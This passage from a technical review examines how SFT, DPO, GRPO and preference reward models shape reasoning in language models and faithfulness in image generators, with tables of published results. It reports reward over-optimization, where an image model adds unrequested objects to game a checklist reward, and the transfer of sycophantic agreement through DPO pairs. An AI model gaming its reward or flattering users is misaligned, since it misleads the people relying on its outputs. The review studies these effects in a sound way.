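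A more recent experiment splits the two jobs between training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on GSM8K solutions containing realistic mistakes they had inserted. They varied the kind of mistake, its position and the share of corrupted solutions, producing 361 versions of the training data, including a clean one. They then trained every model with GRPO on correct problems. All the scores below are pass@2.

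| Supervised data | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Entirely corrupted solutions, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

The eight examples in the last row were simple addition problems with false answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They could teach the model how to lay out a solution but nothing useful about arithmetic. Yet they prepared it for reinforcement learning better than thousands of correct solutions did. Across all versions, accuracy after the supervised stage was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after GRPO.

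Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised training provides the form and that reasoning develops through reinforcement learning. The first claim is convincing, but the second needs qualification. Their grader accepted answers only in an exact format, so a model that had never seen the format could lose marks despite correct arithmetic. With 32 attempts per problem, the model that skipped supervised training reached 80.1%, and the others were less than 10 points ahead. Much of the reasoning that seemed missing with two attempts therefore appeared with 32. The experiment also covers only one small model and one fairly easy benchmark, and its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards rather than preferences.

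### What a comparison teaches

Preference data can contain correct reasoning and good style at the same time, and a short result shows how DPO weighs them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions:

q\*(y) ∝ p0(y) × [p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y)]^(1/β)

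This formula has the same form as the ideal result of reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the ratio in place of the reward. DPO makes an answer more likely if it resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones. The formula doesn't separate the differences the developer cared about from any other differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

Suppose that 60% of the chosen answers are correct and 80% are polished, while 50% of the rejected answers are correct and 40% are polished. Suppose too that correctness and polish are independent, both in these answers and in the starting model. At β = 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 and the odds of a polished one by 6. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 58 and the odds of a polished one by about 60 million. If chosen and rejected answers were correct equally often,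 training would leave the odds of a correct answer unchanged at any β and would change only the polish.

Judges can easily produce data like this because they can see polish at a glance but may have to work to find an error. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The chat-trained model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5%. Using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, GPT-4o rated the chat-trained model's answer better on 84.4% of the questions and the mathematics-trained model's answer better on 0.24%.

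Those percentages imply that the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all the questions. DPO on those verdicts would teach a model to sound like a chatbot while getting arithmetic wrong. On questions that required several linked facts, however, the same judge favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

Human votes can be biased. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to about 51. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. They suspect that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

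Changing how a judge scores answers can improve the trained model. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for several aspects. Training on preference pairs built from the average of the aspect scores led to a higher reasoning score than training on pairs built from the overall score (50.9 versus 48.8). Truthfulness and instruction following also improved, but coding fell by 0.6.

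AlpacaEval uses a language model as judge, and Apertus's last round of DPO used a different language model to pick the more helpful answer. Part of the rise in Apertus's AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4 may therefore reflect preferences that the two judges share. The falling rate of degenerate outputs suggests that the model also improved.

### Pairs that improve reasoning

Preference training should improve reasoning if the chosen answers contain better reasoning than the rejected ones. Developers of models for mathematics had already tried this by pairing a solution that reaches the right answer with one that doesn't, as in Pang and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). Ettinger and colleagues used a simpler method, called delta learning, for Olmo 3. For each prompt, they took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, a capable reasoning model, and the rejected answer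 from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without checking whether either was correct.

They also tested whether training on the chosen answers alone would have been enough. The table compares a development version of the 7B model after more supervised training on the chosen answers with the same version after DPO on the pairs.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
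| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

The same answers hurt when the model imitated them but helped when they were the chosen answers in preference pairs. Pan and colleagues' formula offers an explanation. If a model is right 70% of the time, the chosen answers 60% and the rejected answers 20%, imitation pulls the model down towards 60%. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the model's odds of being right by the ratio of the odds in the two groups, which is 6, and so raises its accuracy from 70% to 93%. The chosen answers help, even though they are weaker than the model's own, because they are better than the rejected ones.

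Pan and colleagues interpret their own work differently. They find that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that varying the rejected ones changes little, and they consider it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than its chosen data. Their formula does allow a model to do so if the rejected answers are worse than the model's own. Olmo's result compares DPO with imitation, not one set of rejected answers with another, so it doesn't refute their experiments. But it does show that DPO can work even when the chosen answers aren't good enough to imitate.

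In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated which difference between the two responses in a preference pair improves the model. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematical solutions. Pairs from two weak models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, helped about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 sorted by correctness. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse, as with Olmo.

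They then built pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The starting model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong answer over another gave the worst, 71.9%. Even training it to prefer wrong answers over right ones improved the model, so correctness can't explain most of the gain.

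Lee and colleagues attribute the training signal in preference pairs to the quality of the reasoning. They used a language model to score solutions on five aspects, and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) most reliably identified useful pairs. On hard mathematics, training on 5,000 pairs with large quality gaps came within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500. When a stronger model wrote the chosen solutions, the coherence gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened. Science and coding scores rose steadily, but mathematics scores hardly changed.

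The result with reversed pairs is also hard to explain this way. Right answers presumably tend to have better reasoning, so preferring wrong ones should teach worse reasoning. The gain was under 2 points in all four cases, and some of it might come from DPO on mathematical text regardless of which answers are preferred. A run with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random would help settle this.

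Studies disagree on whether training on such pairs teaches a model to solve new problems. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO raised both Olmo's pass@k and its single-attempt accuracy on AIME, and they argue that it expanded what the model could reason through. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which studies agents that produce formal, checkable reasoning, reports nearly the opposite. At 4 billion parameters, the versions before and after DPO both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the earlier version solved another 8. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of verified correct results by 4.6 percentage points but added only 7 solved problems. This is sharpening, meaning that the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the test may have been too easy to show anything else. The 27B results cover 7,254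 problems, so if the smaller models faced the same set, they left hardly any unsolved.

### The preference margin and reasoning

During DPO, developers often watch the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answers over the rejected ones relative to its starting point. A rising margin means that training is meeting its objective, but Pollanen (2026) warns in *The Viscosity of Logic* that the margin can rise while reasoning gets worse. He trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, and for LLaMA-2-7B the margin had a correlation of −0.91 with a logic score.

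This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The logic score measures the average difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers to three short problems, rather than accuracy. For Mistral-7B the corresponding correlation was +0.27, so even the direction didn't hold for a second model. Also, the margin in DPO's loss contains β as a factor, so changing β changes the scale of the measurement as well as the model.

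Pollanen also reports that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic score was strongly negative, but the logic score at that β is −0.02 in his table, which is practically zero. His practical advice still holds despite these problems. A developer who wants to know whether DPO has damaged reasoning should test reasoning directly, with several random seeds, rather than infer the damage from the margin.

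### Differences that nobody chose

If DPO passes on whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, it should also pass on unintended traits. The sycophancy in the smaller Olmo 3 model looks like an example. Half of the preference data for its chat version consisted of delta-learning pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models, and GPT judged the other half. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* compares training on each half alone, and the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement. Pairing a strong model with a weak one had improved reasoning in Olmo's thinking version, but in the chat version it apparently also transferred the strong model's tendency to agree.

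Other failures barely change with training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured whether Olmo 3 gives less credit to sources with incoherent methods or fabricated statistics. Its sensitivity to bad methods was 0.44 after supervised training, 0.39 after DPO and 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Its sensitivity to fabricated statistics was 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 at the same stages. These figures can't show whether the model is unable to spot invented numbers or is able to but was never rewarded for it. Ordinary preference data would do little to reward it, since the chosen answers probably don't catch such numbers more often than the rejected ones do.

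The claim that preference training fixes only style is too general. It is roughly right for pairs that the judge compared mostly on style, but wrong for pairs that differ in the quality of their reasoning. Before using DPO to fix a particular failure, a developer should check a sample of the pairs for it. If the failure is equally common in the chosen and rejected answers, the pairs contain no direct signal to correct it, no matter how many there are.

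## Why can preference-tuned images look better yet follow the prompt no better?

People judging pictures can favour polish over correctness, just as they can with text. A viewer notices colour and lighting at once, but may have to reread the prompt to see that a cup is on the wrong side of an umbrella. Training on such choices could make pictures more attractive without much improving their layout. Several experiments have had roughly this result. In others, changing the reward or the way the comparisons were built made pictures more faithful to the prompt.

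### How choices become a score

Most of this research relies on four reward models: PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023); *ImageReward* (2023); HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023); and *HPSv3* (2025). All four learned from people's choices between images for the same prompt, but the instructions for choosing differed.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Who chose | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
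| PickScore | About 500,000 | Web users who wrote their own prompts | Whichever image the user preferred |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Annotators from a data company | Overall ranking, after rating fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | Contract workers | Image quality first, then fit to the prompt |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Discord users | Looks, fit to the prompt and coherence, with no fixed standard |

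*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of image reward models, notes that the annotators' rule for HPSv2 put quality ahead of fit to the prompt. An annotator who followed that rule would choose a beautiful picture with a cup on the wrong side over a plain one with it on the correct side.

The older reward models build on networks that match images with text. One of these, CLIP, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the caption fits. The Human Preference Score uses a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices of images. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) gives its formula as 100 times the cosine similarity of the two lists. This number originally measured only how well a caption fits an image, but after fine-tuning it also rises with whatever else made people choose an image.

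Training links scores to choices as it does in RLHF for language models. Suppose that good looks add 1.4 points and correct placement adds 0.4. Between two equally attractive pictures, 60% of people would choose the correct one, so they do care about placement. But an attractive picture with the wrong layout still scores a full point higher than a plain, correct one. The score alone can't show whether looks or placement decided a choice, and neither can the data. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists the datasets behind PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 as having no separate preferences for different aspects.

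HPSv3 was trained only on image pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This filter removes careless votes, but it could also remove many of the pairs in which one image looks better and the other follows the prompt better, because annotators would tend to disagree on those.

A preference reward ranks images even when none of them follows the prompt. If every image in a GRPO group has the cup on the wrong side, a layout checker gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. A preference reward still scores the better-looking ones higher, so training improves how the images look without correcting the cup's position.

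### Diffusion-DPO by category

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators in a method called Diffusion-DPO. These generators don't readily give the probability of a finished image, so the method uses a substitute. It adds noise to the preferred and rejected images and measures how well the network predicts that noise, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model:

s(x) = new model's squared error on x − starting model's squared error on x

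loss = −log σ(β × [s(rejected) − s(preferred)])

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls when the new model gets better at reconstructing the preferred image relative to the rejected one.

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the open model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) before and after Diffusion-DPO. The comparison uses T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of short prompts about the attributes, relations and numbers of objects.

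| Category | SDXL | After Diffusion-DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 52.42 | 51.96 | −0.46 |
| Shape | 44.95 | 45.11 | +0.16 |
| Texture | 50.11 | 50.43 | +0.32 |
| 2D spatial relations | 17.92 | 16.31 | −1.61 |
| 3D spatial relations | 31.75 | 30.78 | −0.97 |
| Numeracy | 47.73 | 48.22 | +0.49 |
| Complex prompts | 34.85 | 35.01 | +0.16 |

Scores in five of the seven categories changed by less than half a point, and both spatial categories got worse. On another set of prompts, the same training raised SDXL's PickScore, HPS and ImageReward scores, with ImageReward rising from 0.80 to 0.99. The score from a separate predictor of aesthetic quality, which ignores the prompt, hardly changed.

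Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) later got a different result for colour. In *ToPO*, they tested the released Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL on the original T2I-CompBench, where colour rose from 62.8 to 71.8 and shape from 48.8 to 53.8. Their colour score for SDXL without Diffusion-DPO is 10 points higher than Chen, Lin and colleagues' score, so the two evaluations must differ in more than the training. Neither found an improvement in position. On GenEval, the share of images with correct positions fell from 12.75% to 10.75%, a drop small enough to be chance. It is therefore unclear whether Diffusion-DPO helps SDXL with colour, and there is little sign that it helps with layout.

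Xu and colleagues attribute this to the way the loss spreads each label over the whole image. Suppose a prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and one image wins because the number is legible. Diffusion-DPO applies that preference equally to the background, the pose and the lighting. Their method, ToPO, gives more weight to regions that differ between the two images and correspond to words in the prompt. It raised SDXL's position score to 16.75%, although its average on T2I-CompBench was practically the same as Diffusion-DPO's. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing these weights with uniform ones lowered the GenEval average from 0.509 to 0.471. Better use of the same pairs helps a little, but SDXL still fails about five in six position prompts.

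### One model, different rewards

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on the cause. Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, on 10,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people vote on the outputs of competing models. Only the reward differed between runs.

One reward was HPSv3, and another was a checklist that measures how faithfully the image follows the prompt. A language model splits each prompt into yes/no questions, about 18 on average, and a second model answers them by looking at the image. "A red cat sitting on a blue chair" becomes five questions: whether there is a cat, whether it is red, whether there is a chair, whether it is blue, and whether the cat is sitting on it. If there is no cat, the questions about its colour and position automatically count as failures, so a picture of an empty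 blue chair scores 2 out of 5, even if something else in it is red. The model chosen to answer the questions was right on 91.9% of the 1,810 that a person had also answered.

Training on HPSv3 alone raised the model's HPSv3 score on 1,000 held-out prompts by 33% and lowered its faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% and improved neither HPSv3 nor PickScore. Because the scales differ, only the directions of these changes are comparable.

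Since the two runs differed only in the reward, the reward must explain why faithfulness fell in one and rose in the other. The loss is preference misalignment caused by training, not a lack of ability, because the model produced more faithful images before training. The gain from the checklist shows that the starting model wasn't at its limit. But Ban, Xie and colleagues don't report how often the model succeeded on each prompt across many seeds, so the gain could be sharpening, new coverage or both.

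The HPSv3 run may also have over-optimized its reward. Training raised the model's HPSv3 score, but when Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of images for both faithfulness and overall quality, it preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 32.9% of the time.

On a second open model, FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, so the two goals evidently don't have to conflict.

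Ban, Xie and colleagues also tested the trained models on Arena-T2I Hard, their benchmark of 310 long prompts with about 30 questions each. These are the shares of questions that the images satisfied:

| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
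| Four general rewards together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.529 |

HPSv3 lowered faithfulness in one model and slightly raised it in the other, so the effect of preference rewards on faithfulness is small and unpredictable. Combining PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and a fourth general reward didn't improve faithfulness either, but adding the checklist to PickScore improved it in both models. The benchmark favours models trained with the checklist because it uses the same kind of checklist, although a different model judged the answers. Human voters, who had no checklist, also preferred the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore and the checklist, but by a smaller margin, choosing it over the untrained model 55.9% of the time and over the PickScore version 56.2% of the time.

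For the combined run, Ban, Xie and colleagues put the two rewards on a common scale within each group of images before adding them, so that the reward with the larger spread wouldn't dominate. This version won only 51.3% of direct comparisons with a simple weighted sum, so most of the benefit probably came from including the checklist rather than the rescaling.

### Popularity and faithfulness

If voters often put looks first, a model can be popular without following prompts closely. Ban, Xie and colleagues compared 11 commercial systems' ranks on Arena's public leaderboard with their faithfulness scores on Arena-T2I Hard. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 for faithfulness, with a score of 0.787. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but tenth of the 11 for faithfulness, with a score of 0.609.

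They conclude that popularity fails to predict faithfulness, which is too strong. Gemini 3 Pro Image had both the most votes in its favour and the best faithfulness score of the group, while Ideogram 3 came last on both. Across all 11 systems, the rank correlation is about 0.64. More popular models tend to be more faithful, but there are large exceptions, so a developer who needs faithful images should measure faithfulness directly.

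### Five million votes

A larger and better reward model might solve the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 5 million Arena votes. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a much larger successor to FLUX.1-dev.

Optimizing this reward alone kept raising the score, but image quality soon stopped improving and then fell. Even the best version saved during training beat the untrained model in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 41.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. On a second model, Ideogram 4, the win rates were 26.6% and 28.5%, despite an extra reward for legible text. The images drifted toward generic decoration and sometimes left out things specified in the prompt.

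A model trained only on a faithfulness checklist won just 36.6% of overall comparisons with the untrained FLUX.2-dev, because its images lost detail and style. Combining the checklist with the preference reward raised the figure to 58.9%, but the model began adding extra objects. When one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model drew the steam and also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Extra objects like this can make a checklist item easier to recognise, so the reward encouraged the model to add them.

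Ban, Hsu and colleagues responded with a second checklist that penalises unwanted additions, but only for prompts whose wording calls for strict adherence. A prompt for an Impressionist country road, for example, allows added flowers. This raised the win rate to 64.2%. They then examined 205 of the new model's failures and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism in place of a requested illustration style. In a second run, a detector cancelled any positive preference reward for images with these faults. Avoiding the faults earned no extra reward, so the model had no new score to exploit. Averaging the weight changes from the two runs gave a win rate of 66.0%.

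Public voters also preferred the final model. Its Arena score rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4 gained only about 20 points, close to the margin of error. All the results come from single training runs.

The extra votes did help as part of the combined reward. The win rate was 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. More votes make the preference score more accurate, but they don't separate how good an image looks from how well it follows the prompt.

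### Unattractive images on request

Looking good and following the prompt conflict most plainly when a user wants an image that most people would find unattractive. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request effects such as blur, poor lighting or clashing colours. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, then gave reward models both images and the rewritten caption. A reward model should choose the image with the requested effects.

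HPSv3 preferred the image that showed the requested effects only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 chose correctly 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. BLIP, an image-text matching model without preference training, was right 96.5% of the time, and CLIP 91%. Since ImageReward builds on BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2.1 build on CLIP, the starting networks could already recognise the requested effects. Preference training made them worse at choosing the images that showed those effects. A language model supplied the correct answers, but its verdicts agreed closely with human ones.

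Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to show anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt described an angry person, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time, while BLIP did so 96% of the time.

Image generators trained on such rewards can inherit the bias. One example is DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained partly on HPSv2.1. In only about 36% of cases, its images from the rewritten prompts matched those prompts better than images from the original captions did. It could draw happy faces on request but usually failed with negative emotions. By contrast, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore succeeded about as often as its base model, even though its images scored as more conventionally attractive. The strength of the effect therefore depends on the reward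 and the training.

Optimizing for a reward model can also change details that the prompt left open. Abdel Magid and colleagues kept several generators' weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the reward. For prompts that didn't mention race, optimizing HPS or ImageReward changed images of Black people so much that a classifier labelled more than 80% of them as white. Since the prompts didn't specify race, a faithfulness score wouldn't necessarily detect this change.

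### Comparisons built around composition

Preference pairs can teach composition if the two images differ mainly in composition. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, built pairs this way for their method, BiDPO. They generated a picture, wrote an accurate caption for it, then edited one feature in both, such as the colour of a ball. Each image has one caption that fits and another that is nearly identical but wrong.

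BiDPO trains the model to prefer the caption that fits each image. The two images in a pair look almost equally good, so the model can learn little from differences in visual quality. For attributes such as colour, the loss weights the edited objects twice as heavily as the rest of the image. Spatial relations are harder to edit, so Liu and colleagues generated both images from planned layouts.

They also trained SDXL on the same data in simpler ways. The table gives the share of correct images on GenEval.

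| Task | SDXL | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO on images only | BiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Counting | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Two objects, each in its own colour | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the data didn't help, so the gain came from the comparisons. DPO on images alone improved results for two objects but made counting collapse, leaving the overall score unchanged. Training with captions alone sharply reduced the overall score, to 0.05. Only the combination worked well, and it also raised SDXL's average HPSv2 score from 30.2 to 32.9, another sign that faithfulness and looks can improve together.

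Much of the composition problem remained after BiDPO. SDXL still failed more than 80% of position prompts and more than 75% of prompts with two coloured objects. On GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, the score for individual parts of prompts rose from 50.1 to 56.7, but the score for whole prompts rose only from 9.1 to 10.9. The colour score on T2I-CompBench rose much more, from 58.9 to 79.4. Some of that difference may come from the training data, which included 5,600 captions from T2I-CompBench.

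The small share of spatial examples may not fully explain the weak result for position. Only 8% of the edited images concerned spatial relations, compared with 49% for colour, but counting accounted for just 12% and improved much more. Positions may be harder for SDXL to learn, or the layout pairs may have been worse. Sampling many seeds per position prompt before training would help show whether correct layouts were rare or practically absent.

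Wan and Chang (2025), in *CompAlign*, argue that simple human preferences give too little guidance for scenes with several objects, because choosing the better of two partly correct images is subjective. They had a model check each requested object separately and labelled an image good if enough checks passed. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these labels raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 46.9%, but made it slightly worse at arranging four objects in two rows. The test used only about 90 prompts, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

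Results from Chen, Lin and colleagues' own method show more clearly that a better signal helps little when a model almost never succeeds at a task. The method extends DPO from pairs to groups of 32 images that the model generates itself, and scores each image with an object detector or a text reader. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, exact counting rose from 41.8% to 61.1% and correct text from 12.8% to 28.1%. For Wan2.1, a smaller model, counting rose from 29.3% to 52.2%, but correct text rose only from 1.1% to 2.3%. Both models were trained with the same reward for text, but Wan2.1 produced almost no correct text to reinforce. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest teaching a missing skill like this through supervised fine-tuning first, then using their method to make it more reliable.

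## Does reinforcement learning give language models new reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can more than double how often a language model solves a mathematical problem on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model has gained new abilities. Some argue that training only makes correct solutions more frequent (sharpening), and that the base model would have found them with enough attempts. Others argue that the trained model solves problems that the base model could not (new coverage). The usual test is to give both models hundreds of attempts at each problem. The gain was mostly sharpening if the base model catches up, and the trained model has new coverage if it stays ahead.

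### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on many open models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each model with a version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

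With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30%. The base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already been through supervised training.

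A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning. Among the hardest problems left, the base model had a sound solution for five of the six clear cases and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't explain the base model's success.

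They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a consecutive range of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed but failed four that its starting model solved.

The length of training matters a lot. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B performed on separate test problems before and during GRPO training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

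| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Nearly all of the first-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised the Omni-MATH score by about 3 points at k = 1 and lowered it by more than 4 at k = 256. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms. At k = 256, models trained with three of them slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test, and models trained with all five did on MATH500. The differences are only a handful of problems, but they don't fit the claim that base models consistently do better at large k.

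Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. But they checked this on only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution have a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the perplexity rises by only 8%, but the solution becomes about 10^34 times less likely. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity and still contain a few choices that the base model would almost never make together.

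*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internal representations and reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic. Reinforcement learning changed the distribution of final outputs but did not change how the model represents its reasoning errors.

### Losses that hide gains

A lower total at k = 256 means that the model lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training will inevitably look bad on this measure, whether or not the model is learning anything new.

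One argument starts from the small groups of samples used in training. If a model solves a problem once in eight samples, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Even a true rate of 1% would give it a 92% chance. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can concentrate the model on a few favoured solutions, and that narrowing can spread to other problems. Only problems with no success in eight samples leave much room for improvement in pass@256.

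They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so.

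Some of those gains would happen without any training. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of samples, it has a 46% chance of failing on all 256 samples and a 54% chance of solving it at least once in a fresh set of 256. If nothing has changed, about as many problems should go from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved. An excess of losses is therefore good evidence of real losses, while the gains are harder to interpret.

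Yuan and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers in the current group were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from such groups because it subtracts the group's average reward. Yuan and colleagues did not subtract it, and they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training pushed the model away from the wrong answers it had sampled and left more probability for all others.

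The full method gives most of the weight to such problems. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks it ended within half a point of the base model. So the method mostly prevented the usual loss, with a small sign of a gain on the hardest set. Its first-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's.

Part of the gain from ordinary training comes from learning to put the answer where the checker can find it. When Yuan and colleagues accepted any boxed expression as an answer, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. This learning may also account for some of the gains from random rewards.

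Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers a related explanation for the losses. If the base model solves a problem only rarely, most training groups contain no correct solution to reinforce. Updates from easier problems keep making the model more confident, and the rare solution may disappear before training samples it. This is plausible, but problems with the reported figures make the paper better read as a hypothesis than as a second measurement of the loss. Zhou reports a fall in pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%, and both figures match Yue and colleagues' table to the decimal, as do all but one of the corresponding scores for k = 1 and for MATH500. Zhou also counts an average of 654 lost problems in the group that the base model rarely solves, but only 201 lost problems overall, and these counts can't both be right if they cover the same 3,000 problems.

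### Evidence of new coverage

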